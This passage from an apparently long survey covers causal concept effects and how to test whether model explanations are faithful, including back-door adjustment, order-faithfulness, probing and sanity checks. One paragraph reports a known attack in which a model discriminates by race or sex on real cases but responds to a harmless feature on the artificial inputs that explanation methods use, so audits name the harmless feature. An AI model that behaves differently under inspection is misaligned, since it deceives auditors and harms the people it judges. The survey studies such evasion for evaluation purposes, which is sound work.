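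Pearl's back-door criterion is a rule for choosing which variables to hold fixed. A back-door path between a concept and an outcome is a chain of arrows, in any direction, that begins with an arrow pointing into the concept. In this case the path is degree ← gender → score. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the concept affects. We can then compare cases with equal values of Z and average the results:

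E[Y | do(C = c)] = Σ_z E[Y | C = c, Z = z] P(Z = z).

Among men, the average score is 0.7 with a degree and 0.3 without. Among women, it is 0.6 and 0.2. The difference is 0.4 in both groups, so the average difference is also 0.4, which is correct.

A variable can block a back-door path without being a common cause. In Gat and colleagues' medical example, one disease causes both a cough and a loss of taste, which creates the back-door path cough ← disease → loss of taste → text → classifier's output. Holding loss of taste fixed blocks this path, even if the patient's disease is unknown.

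The ban on variables that the concept affects rules out mediators, such as education. Comparing men and women with the same education gives a difference of 0.10, which is the direct effect, not the total one. The ban also rules out colliders, which are effects of both the concept and the outcome. Suppose another classifier ignores gender and gives a high score to half of the men and half of the women. The firm interviews everyone with a high score, as well as all the women. Every man it interviews has a high score but only half of the women do, so an analyst who looked only at the interview files would conclude that the classifier favours men.

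When a text is edited to change one concept, anything that concept doesn't affect should stay the same. Confounders should therefore stay fixed, while mediators and colliders may change. Gat and colleagues use the causal graph to decide which concepts to hold fixed when they prompt a language model to edit a text. They also hold the mediators fixed when they want to estimate a direct effect.

### Taking a concept out

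So far, changing a concept has meant giving it another value. Researchers also remove concepts by editing the text until a reader can't tell what the value was. Removing a concept can give very different results from replacing its value. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a low-income man and a rich man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. Asked which of them is generally incompetent, the models almost always answered that this was undetermined.

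When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who was asking for help. When they instead swapped the descriptions, so that this man was rich rather than poor, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him. Claude's answers hardly changed in either case. Removal measures the effect of mentioning wealth at all, which here probably came from safety training that makes models decline to judge people by social group. Swapping the descriptions keeps wealth in the question and changes only which man is rich, so an average over both kinds of edit would hide the difference between the two effects.

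Removing a concept from a text makes good sense when the concept is a symptom. Patients without a cough usually don't mention coughing, so deleting the cough from a message produces one that a patient without a cough might have sent. But every job applicant has an age, so deleting it from a CV produces the CV of someone who is just as old and didn't say so. The classifier may still infer the age from a graduation date, or the omission itself may affect its output. The score for this CV is therefore not a neutral baseline for the effect of age.

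Restaurant reviews have the same problem. Every diner gets some kind of service, so the value "unknown" in Abraham and colleagues' dataset describes the review rather than the meal. Each concept has three values and can therefore change in six ways, four of which start or end at "unknown".

For medical questions, Matton and colleagues removed concepts rather than replacing their values, because they found it hard to judge what a small change in a clinical value would mean. Their example is raising a patient's ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, from 30 to 35. If the model's answer doesn't change, the model might be insensitive to heart function, or the difference might not matter.

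### Concepts nobody listed

We can't hold a confounder fixed if nobody recorded it. If the CVs in the hiring example had no label for gender, we could not correct the estimated degree effect of 0.44. The error is the effect of the hidden concept multiplied by the difference in how common it is between CVs with and without a degree, which here is −0.1 × (0.25 − 0.67) ≈ +0.04. It disappears if the hidden concept has no effect on the score or is equally common in both groups, but collecting more CVs doesn't reduce it.

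In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) analyse this bias for explanations that approximate a model's output by a weighted sum of concepts. To reduce it, they take a language model's internal representation of each text and subtract whatever a linear function of the listed concepts can predict. They add the remainder to the sum as "pseudo-concepts" meant to stand in for the missing ones. On the restaurant reviews, with two of the four concepts hidden and BERT (a small language model) as the explained model, the average error was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for a similar method without pseudo-concepts.

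This improvement probably comes from how Gao and Chen calculate an effect. They subtract the model's actual output for the original text from the approximation's prediction for the changed concepts. Pseudo-concepts make the approximation more accurate for each text, so less of its error ends up in the estimated effect. The bias from the hidden confounder remains, because pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with the listed concepts by construction, and adding such variables to a least-squares fit leaves the existing weights unchanged.

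*Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2021) addresses a hidden factor that affects both an image and the labels people give its concepts. It uses a dataset of 11,788 photos of birds from 200 species, labelled with 312 concepts such as back colour. For 112 concepts, a network predicted the annotators' labels better from the photo than from the species. The ten concepts with the largest gaps were all colours, which the surroundings in a photo can easily distort.

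Their remedy borrows from instrumental variables, a technique that uses a variable related to the treatment but not to the confounder. Here that variable is the species, y. The model for a concept label is c = f(y) + h(u) + ε, where u is the hidden factor and ε is noise. If u and ε are independent of y, then averaging over all photos of a species gives

E[c | y] = f(y) + constant,

and the hidden factor drops out. So they replace each concept label with its average for the species, train a network to predict these averages from photos, and then predict the species from the network's output.

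In simulations, the ordinary method stayed biased even with a million examples. The correction brought the estimated concepts closer to the true ones, and recovered them almost perfectly when the hidden factor and the class affected separate parts of the data. On the bird photos, the correction improved the ranking of concepts by importance and the accuracy of the predictions.

The method doesn't need a complete list of concepts, but the hidden factor must be independent of the class. That is doubtful for birds, because gulls tend to appear in front of water and woodpeckers in front of trees. Averaging over a species therefore doesn't remove the background. The averages also give every photo of a species the same concept values, even if one bird is young and lacks the usual markings. And because the method trains a new model using the true species, its results explain that model and not an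 existing classifier.

UnCoVAEr, a method from *Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding*, tries to recover the hidden confounder from the image. This is promising for explaining classifiers because a classifier's output depends only on the pixels, so an unlisted factor can confound the estimate only if it leaves some trace in them. UnCoVAEr trains a variational autoencoder to extract a representation of the confounder, also using the listed concepts and the outcome, and then adjusts for that representation with the back-door formula.

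The researchers prove that the representation is sufficient for this adjustment under what they call standard assumptions. On handwritten digits and celebrity photos, their estimates had less bias than those of methods that adjust for image features, generate counterfactuals or use other latent-variable models. The estimates may still be biased, however, and results from CEVAE, an older autoencoder that also infers hidden confounders, are a reason for caution. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) showed that CEVAE worked in some simple settings but gave wrong effects when the hidden variable was misspecified or the data were complex.

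Without such assumptions, the data may not determine a single answer. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) varies one weight in the training of an image generator. The resulting generators fit the observed images almost equally well but make different predictions about the same intervention. Comparing them reveals some of the uncertainty that a single estimate leaves out, but how to find the full range of possible effects is still an open question.

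### Who draws the graph

All of these decisions depend on a causal graph, which somebody has to draw. If an analyst leaves out the arrow from gender to education in the hiring example, they will report a total effect of −0.10 instead of the correct −0.26. Reversing an arrow can be just as bad. Gat and colleagues assume that coughing causes a sore throat. If a sore throat caused coughing instead, it would be a confounder and would have to stay the same in the counterfactual with a milder cough.

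*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) makes the graph an explicit part of the explanation. The framework combines the explained model, a causal model of the concepts, and a mapping that turns concepts and unlisted factors into an image or text. Its explanations describe total effects, because a change to one concept passes on to the concepts it affects. Making a person older, for example, also makes grey hair and glasses more likely.

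A precise answer requires the exact equations of the causal model. No amount of data, even from experiments, can reveal these equations, and there is no automated way to check them. If they are only partly known, Bjøru and colleagues calculate an interval that contains the answer.

We can work out such an interval for a woman in the hiring example who has no degree and scores 0.2. If she had been a man, she would have scored 0.3 without a degree and 0.7 with one, but we don't know whether she would have had one.

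1. We know that 60% of applicants would have a degree as men and 20% would have one as women. We don't know how much these groups overlap.
2. The share who would have a degree as men but not as women is therefore at least 40% (if the smaller group lies entirely inside the larger) and at most 60% (if they don't overlap).
3. Since 80% would have no degree as women, the chance that she would have had one as a man is between 40/80 = 50% and 60/80 = 75%.
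4. Her expected score as a man is between 0.5 and 0.6, so the total effect for her is between +0.30 and +0.40.

In every case, the average total effect over all women is +0.26 and her direct effect is +0.10. Only the total effect for an individual is uncertain, and an applicant who asks "what if I had been a man?" may well mean that effect.

Bjøru and colleagues also assume that the listed concepts are independent of the unlisted factors. Their demonstration on celebrity photos doesn't satisfy this assumption because, for simplicity, they represent the unlisted factors with the whole original photo, which also shows the listed concepts. They had a language model decide the direction of the arrows in the graph and required some pairs of concepts, such as age and gender, to be independent.

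They chose the concepts by checking which of the dataset's labels correlated most strongly with the attribute that the classifier predicts. This is a practical way to get a short list, but it selects concepts that correlate with youth or attractiveness in the photos, and the classifier may use something else. If it relied on lighting, which the dataset doesn't label, no explanation built from this list would include it.

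## What makes an explanation faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. For example, an explanation of a face classifier that leaves out lighting can convince readers even if lighting affected the output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

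### Convincing people

We can't test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. People also tend to judge an explanation by how the model ought to work. If a hiring model lowers an applicant's score because she plays netball, a faithful explanation will mention netball, and most readers will find it absurd.

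Checking whether an explanation improves people's decisions is a weak test of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, so their decisions would improve, even though the highlights don't show what the model used.

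### Encoded or used

A model may not use all the information it contains. Researchers often look for a concept with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the model's activations (the numbers the model computes between input and output). If a probe can predict applicants' gender from a hiring model's activations, the activations contain information about gender, but the score the model gives an applicant may not depend on that information.

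For example, suppose a network turns each CV into two numbers. The first is 1 if the applicant has a degree, the second is 1 if the applicant is a woman, and the network's output is 0.3 + 0.4 × first + 0 × second. A probe will identify gender correctly every time, but changing the second number never changes the output.

A probe may not have found the concept it is meant to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe for parts of speech might rely on word frequency, which is correlated with them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simple probe that recovers parts of speech from BERT with over 97% accuracy. This accuracy is not conclusive, because probes of similar capacity can also reach high accuracy on random labels by memorising them.

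To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds, we have to change that information and see what happens to the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an experiment that did this by removing what a probe had found. The probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the removal mattered. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reported informative probes for spatial information in two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Changing the activations along the probe's direction worked as intended in Chameleon-7B but had no selective effect in BAGEL, even when the researchers changed 16 directions instead of one.

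### Getting the order right

The requirement that an explanation accurately represent how the model reached its output is still vague. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently. They argue that this is to be expected because the requirement doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

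Gat and colleagues propose a precise minimum requirement, which they call order-faithfulness: an explanation method must rank concepts in the order of their true causal effects. Let S(f, C, c → c′) be the score that a method gives to changing concept C from c to c′, where the explained model f returns a single number. The method is order-faithful for two such changes if

E[S(f, C₁, c₁ → c₁′)] > E[S(f, C₂, c₂ → c₂′)] ⟺ CaCE_f(C₁, c₁ → c₁′) > CaCE_f(C₂, c₂ → c₂′).

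The symbol ⟺ means "if and only if", and the averages on the left are over the datasets that the method might receive.

Gat and colleagues mention a hiring model that might put gender above experience. Suppose its score is

0.2 + 0.40 × degree + 0.15 × man + 0.10 × experience,

where each concept is 0 or 1. None of the concepts affects another, but applicants from large cities are more likely to have both a degree and work experience. As a result, 60% of experienced applicants have a degree, compared with 20% of the others. Gender is unrelated to both.

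Changing an applicant from a woman to a man raises the score by 0.15, and adding experience raises it by 0.10, so an order-faithful method must rank gender above experience. An auditor who compares only average scores will get 0.15 for gender and 0.10 + 0.40 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.26 for experience, and will wrongly report that experience matters more to this model than gender.

Order-faithfulness is in some ways a weak requirement, because it ignores how far apart an explanation's scores are. If gender has a larger effect than experience, scores of 2 and 1 satisfy it, as do scores of 100 and 1. Gat and colleagues present it as necessary for faithfulness, not sufficient. The ranking also takes account of sign, so a change that raises the model's score by 0.10 ranks above one that lowers it by 0.40. To rank concepts by strength, we have to compare the changes that raise the model's score.

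And because the definition concerns averages over datasets, an order-faithful method can still get the order wrong on any one dataset. *TimeSAE* (2026), which explains models of time series, gives a condition that rules this out: the total approximation error must be less than half the gap between the two effects. In the hiring example the gap is 0.05, so the error would have to be below 0.025. (Toker and colleagues have since turned order-faithfulness into a benchmark score.)

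### Why approximate counterfactuals pass

Gat and colleagues prove a theorem with two parts:

1. A method based on approximate counterfactuals is order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of changes.
2. For every data-generating process and non-causal method, there is a slightly modified process, a model and a pair of changes for which the method isn't order-faithful.

The proof of the positive result is short. Let x_c′ be the true counterfactual of a text x, and x̃_c′ the text that stands in for it. Gat and colleagues define an approximate counterfactual as one that satisfies

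f(x̃_c′) = f(x_c′) + ε, with E[ε] = 0.

The method averages f(x̃_c′) − f(x̃_c) over the dataset. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The errors average out to zero, so the expected output for the approximate counterfactuals equals the expected output for the true ones.
2. The expected output for the true counterfactuals is E[f(X) | do(C = c′)], since each of them is the result of that intervention.
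3. The same holds for c, so the method's expected score is exactly the CaCE.
4. A method whose expected scores equal the true effects must rank them correctly.

The method depends on the assumption that the errors the edits cause in the explained model's outputs average zero. The edits can be clumsy as long as these errors cancel out, but errors that mostly go in one direction bias the estimate, however fluent the edits are. Suppose we ask a language model to add work experience to CVs, and in a fifth of them it also adds a degree that the applicant didn't have. The average error is 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, which raises the estimated effect of experience to 0.18 and wrongly ranks it above gender. Averaging over several edits of each CV, which Gat and colleagues recommend, makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't remove this bias.

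The theorem doesn't prove that any particular editor is order-faithful. An editor with biased errors doesn't meet the definition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Such bias does occur, as when one of Goyal and colleagues' image-editing estimators gave 0.04 for an effect of 0.39. But the assumption of unbiased errors is stronger than necessary, since a method that halved every effect would be badly biased and still rank the effects correctly.

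### A hidden factor that reverses the order

Gat and colleagues call a method non-causal if, for each text in the dataset, it uses only the text, the model's output, and the value of the concept in question. Comparing average scores is one such method. To show that such a method can fail, they construct a second model that produces exactly the same data but in which the concepts' effects rank in a different order.

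Take the hiring model f again, but now let all three concepts vary independently. Comparing average scores gives the right answers, 0.40 for a degree and 0.15 for gender. The difference between them, d, is 0.25. Next, add a hidden factor that determines who gets a degree. Say that everyone from an academic family has one and nobody else does. The new model is

f′ = f + 2d × (no degree) − 2d × (no academic family),

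where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise.

| Academic family | Degree | Difference between f′ and f | Occurs without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| No | No | +0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | Yes |
| Yes | No | +0.5 | No |
| No | Yes | −0.5 | No |

Only the first two rows occur in real data, so f′ gives every applicant the same score as f. A non-causal method will therefore give the same explanation for both models and put the degree first. But if we intervene and give a degree to someone from a non-academic family, the score under f′ changes by 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10. The change is the same for someone from an academic family, because their score without a degree is 0.5 higher under f′ than under f. This effect is below the 0.15 for gender, so the method's ranking is wrong for f′.

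The general proof works the same way. The effect of the first concept falls by 2d, which takes it from d above the second to d below it. (The printed proof has the two signs in f′ the other way round, which would raise the effect instead. Swapping them fixes the problem.)

This shows that a non-causal method can fail, but not that it usually does. Gat and colleagues design the model to reverse the order, with a hidden factor that predicts the degree perfectly and a correction of just the right size. The theorem doesn't establish how often real models are like this. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that faithfulness is too easy to disprove by counterexample, because every explanation simplifies the model and so is wrong somewhere. They would rather know how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. Goyal and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on that question,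 since comparing average outputs overstated the effect on every dataset they used.

The proof also gives f′ the hidden factor as a direct input, whereas a real classifier receives only the text. For f′ to be a real classifier, a CV would have to contain some trace of the applicant's family. If it does, editing has an advantage, because we can delete the degree from the CV of someone from an academic family, leave the trace in place, and run f′ on the result to reveal the extra 0.5.

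Matching doesn't have this advantage. It looks for a real applicant without a degree who has the same gender and experience. All such applicants come from non-academic families, so matching will estimate +0.40. Gat and colleagues count matching as a counterfactual method, but its errors here don't average zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. The advantage comes from running the model on texts that would not otherwise occur. Methods that delete words and rerun the model also do this, so they don't meet the definition of "non-causal" and the negative result doesn't cover them.

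### Effects and mechanisms

A more basic objection is that even a complete and correct list of concept effects doesn't tell us how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, an assumption that is false even for simple arithmetic.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a neural network that adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or it might add the last two and then the first. Either way, it returns the same sum, and raising any input by 1 raises the output by 1, so we can't tell which method it uses by changing the inputs.

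The post advocates a rival approach called causal abstraction, which intervenes on the network's internal states. Researchers write down a hypothesis about the computation as a small causal model and match each of its variables to a part of the network. They test the match with interchange interventions, which copy an internal state from one run into another. To test whether the network adds the first two numbers first:

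1. Run it on 1, 3 and 5. The output is 9, and according to the hypothesis some part of the network holds the intermediate sum, 4.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. The output is 15, and the same part should now hold 9.
3. Run it on 1, 3 and 5 again, but overwrite that part with its value from the second run. The hypothesis predicts an output of 9 + 5 = 14.

The network that starts with the last two numbers would fail this test. Its intermediate sum is 8 in the first run and 11 in the second, so copying the second sum into the first run gives 1 + 11 = 12. If the predictions are right for all pairs of inputs, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network. If not, the proportion of correct predictions, called interchange intervention accuracy, indicates how close it is to being one. Some networks perform their task perfectly but have an interchange intervention accuracy below 100%.

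Causal abstraction needs access to the activations, which outside auditors often don't have. It also needs the right hypothesis and the right place in the model to test it, and the post calls the number of possible matches astronomically large. Researchers often use probes to narrow them down, which is reasonable as long as they intervene afterwards. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* notes that intervening on activations, like intervening on inputs, can miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same output, as with the two clues to an eating disorder in the last section.

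The two approaches are more compatible than the objection suggests. The post's appendix treats concept effects as a special case of causal abstraction, in which the small causal model contains only the concept and the output. This model can correctly describe the concept's effect on the output, but it leaves out everything between them.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's distinction between observation, intervention and counterfactuals to sort claims about what happens inside a model. Their main example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

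| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The model computes refusal there |
| Intervention: overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | The activations affect refusal in the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new kinds of attack |
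| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked for this prompt | The change would work for other prompts |

In these terms, the CaCE is an interventional quantity and the ICaCE a counterfactual one.

Joshi and colleagues think that most counterfactual claims about language models cannot currently be verified, because they require a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too strict for claims about activations alone, since anyone with access to a deterministic network can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Their view is fair for claims about concepts, where we would need to know what a person would have written if the concept had been different.

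Joshi and colleagues also checked whether researchers' wording matches their evidence, using 186 claims from 50 papers. Between 47% and 54% of the claims, depending on how conventional phrases were counted, could be read as stronger than the method allowed. Typically, a paper reported an intervention on some component and called that component "the circuit" for a behaviour, which suggests that there is no other. Language models classified the claims, and seven of them agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). They stress that the study measures wording and that the underlying findings may be sound.

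### When the effect is enough

The best reply to the objection about mechanisms is that many people who need an explanation don't need to know the mechanism. In the United States, lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to show people where their applications fell short. An applicant who learns that a short credit history lowered the score can act on that without knowing which layer of a network was responsible.

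The order of the effects matters here because a notice lists only the principal reasons. If a method ranks the factors wrongly, the lender may leave out the factor that mattered most.

A correct ranking still depends on whom we compare the applicant with. The official interpretation allows a comparison with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose someone gets 10 points for income and 12 for credit history. Applicants who only just passed average 14 and 18, so the larger shortfall is in credit history (6 points against 4). All applicants average 20 and 19, so the larger shortfall is in income (10 points against 7). Choosing the comparison corresponds to choosing c′ in the definition of order-faithfulness, which leaves that choice to whoever asks the question.

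The reply is less convincing for a developer who has to predict how a model will treat new kinds of input. Suppose one hiring model recognises degrees in general, while another recognises only the names of the ten universities that all current applicants with degrees attended. A degree has the same effect on both models' scores for every current applicant. The developer won't discover the difference until a graduate of an eleventh university applies, unless they have looked inside the models or thought to test such a CV.

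## Why explanations have no ground truth, and the tests used instead

A developer can test a classifier by comparing its predictions with the correct labels. Explanations come with no such labels, and Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues that this follows from what they are for:

1. To mark an explanation of an output, we have to know what the output really depended on.
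2. We use explanation methods on models for which we don't know this. If we could read off the answer, we wouldn't call the model a black box.
3. So wherever we need a method, we have nothing to mark it against.

One option is to test methods on models simple enough to understand, such as a weighted sum of features. Akhavan Rahnama considers this the most reasonable option, though a method that works on a weighted sum may still fail on a neural network. Even for a weighted sum, the correct explanation isn't obvious. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, note that researchers usually treat the weights as the correct explanation of every output. In the last section's hiring model, a degree has a weight of 0.40, but an applicant without a degree gained nothing from it. The usual scores also compare only the order or the signs of the weights,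 so an explanation would score the same whether the model's two weights were 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

Most researchers therefore use indirect tests. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests that need no human judges. It identifies 362 publications that introduce or use such tests and sorts the tests into 41 groups.

### Agreement between methods

Explanation methods often disagree, which removes one reason we might have had to believe them. Rawal and colleagues applied four common methods to a neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. One method, SHAP, counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while another, integrated gradients, counted it as evidence for diabetes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which methods widely treated as interchangeable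 had a median rank correlation below 0.5.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a hiring model's score rises with each year of work experience up to five years and then stays flat. For an applicant with ten years, a method that measures the effect of a tiny change in experience returns zero, while a method that compares the applicant with someone who has no experience returns a large number. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking whether two methods compute the same quantity before drawing any conclusion from their disagreement.

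Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead, because the methods can share a flaw. In the BARS experiment, ConExp and TCAV both gave the bar's colour a high score when the network ignored it.

### Deleting the important parts

A more direct test is to delete the words an explanation names and see whether the output changes. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two common versions. Let s(x) be the explained model's score for the class it predicted, and R the set of words the explanation names.

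- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). Higher is better, because deleting important words should lower the score.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone). Lower is better, because the important words should be enough to keep the score up.

These are two of the measures that can disagree about which explanation is better. In an example with invented scores, a classifier rates the review "Delicious food, never slow" as positive with a score of 0.9.

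| Word named | Score without it | Score for it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

"Delicious" is the better explanation under the sufficiency test, but "never" is better under the comprehensiveness test, because removing "never" leaves a complaint about slow service. The model and its outputs are the same in both tests.

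Deletion also produces text that nobody would write. The model's score for a lone "never" may depend more on how it handles fragments than on how it read the review. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the way of removing words matters. They tested seven language models on four English datasets, with explanations based on attention (how strongly the model draws on each word) and on gradients (how sensitive the output is to each word). The procedure was:

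1. Keep the 20% of words that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Delete the rest, or replace them with words from other texts.
3. Calculate how much of the original score survives, on a scale where 0 is the score for an empty input and 1 is the original score.
4. Do the same for 50 random sets of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and the explanation consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive". The score for an empty input is 0.50. Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, which preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal, and the win rate is 92%. Replacing them instead gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which preserves 39% of the signal and has a win rate of 68%.

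The largest gap between deleting and replacing words occurred with Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The attention-based explanations had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, while the gradient-based ones had about 83% with both. So the choice between deletion and replacement determines which explanation method looks better for this model.

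This was an extreme case. For short texts, the median gap was only 1.7 points. Still, five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset crossed the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence, which is too many for an auditor who will run only one version of the test.

The random sets are probably the more useful part of the design. In a separate comparison on step-by-step reasoning, one explanation had a high comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat random choices only 19% of the time, because deleting almost anything wrecked the output. Explanations, mostly those based on gradients, also lost to random words in 18 of the 56 English deletion tests. In 16 of those 18, the win rate was between 40% and 50%, so most of these explanations were close to random rather than badly misleading.

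Someone can also exploit the model's behaviour on unnatural inputs. Rawal and colleagues repeated a known attack in which a model discriminates by race or sex on real cases but responds to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate, so the explanations name the harmless feature. They checked whether two tests that perturb features would rank accurate explanations above these false ones. The tests failed in 10 of 20 checks. This isn't surprising, because they use the same sort of artificial input as the methods they evaluate.

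### Random weights

Another kind of test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the explanations before and after. If a heatmap of important pixels hardly changes, it can't show much about what the network learned.

Passing the test doesn't show that a method is faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method which returns pure noise scores very well, because two noise images have almost nothing in common. A faithful method can also score badly. Suppose the early layers of a hiring network discard all information about hobbies. Randomising the later layers can't restore it, so hobbies have no effect before or after. A correct explanation will give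 hobbies zero both times, and this similarity will lower the method's score.

Researchers have since applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. A common way to score them is to have a language model describe each feature and check whether the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores were often similar for trained models and for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In the random models, features tended to respond to only one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe.

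Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values without changing the language model. The resulting autoencoders scored almost the same as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on editing the model's knowledge (0.73 compared with 0.72). A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts the model uses.

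### Random concepts

We can also randomise the explanation and check whether a measure of faithfulness detects the change. Kumar and Ahuja did this for the final layer of an image classifier in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026). This layer calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of activations, so its weights are a perfect explanation. They split the weights into "concepts" (directions in the space of activations) and the concepts' importances, then randomised first the importances and then the concepts as well.

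Kumar and Ahuja compared three measures based on reconstructing the classifier's output from the explanation. ConceptSHAP's measure trains an additional network with a million parameters to do this. ICE-Eval (unrelated to Basu and Chakraborty's framework) rebuilds the activations from the concepts without using the importances. Their own measure, SURF, multiplies the strength of each concept in the image by its importance and adds up the results. The table shows how often the reconstruction gave the same top class as the classifier.

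| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE-Eval | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ConceptSHAP's measure rated random concepts far above perfect ones, probably because its additional network can learn to classify the images from almost any set of directions. A version trained with a different objective scored about 6% in all three cases. ICE-Eval gave random concepts lower scores, but it can't detect wrong importances.

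SURF's top-class score barely fell with random importances either, so Kumar and Ahuja also compared the probabilities of all classes. The resulting error ranges from 0 to 1. The perfect explanation scored 0, random importances scored 0.862 and a fully random explanation scored 0.883. Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders did best, with an error of 0.195. Another method matched the top class 98.9% of the time, but its error was 0.628, so it got most of the other probabilities wrong.

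SURF works only for the final layer. It tests whether a set of directions reproduces the classifier's outputs, but a direction that people label "wheel" may respond to something else. We therefore can't infer from a good SURF score how the output would change if a car in the photo had no wheels.

### Ratings by people

People often judge explanations by looking at them. Rawal and colleagues cite a survey of about 300 papers that proposed new methods. It found that about one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, and one in seven included a user study.

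Besides the problems that Jacovi and Goldberg raised, a person who sees a strange explanation can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem. Suppose a heatmap for a photo of a bird highlights the background. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that the method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the classifier ignores the bird. Even if the heatmap highlights the bird, the classifier may be ignoring it and the method may have failed to show this.

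People can't provide ground truth by marking the right answer on a photo in advance. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains that if a bird species appears only in front of trees, an outline of the bird isn't a correct explanation, because the classifier may use the trees. The outline is also the same for every classifier, even if two classifiers rely on different parts of the photo.

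Basu and Chakraborty compared their win rates with how well the explanations matched the words human annotators had marked as reasons. The correlations were below 0.04 for three models, with about 400 examples each. The sample was too small to rule out correlations weaker than about 0.14, but correlations that weak would still make agreement with humans a poor substitute for a test of faithfulness.

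### Predicting the model's outputs

Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. It tests usefulness directly, but user studies are expensive. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models in place of people. The test has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
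2. It sees example texts with the explained model's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each one.
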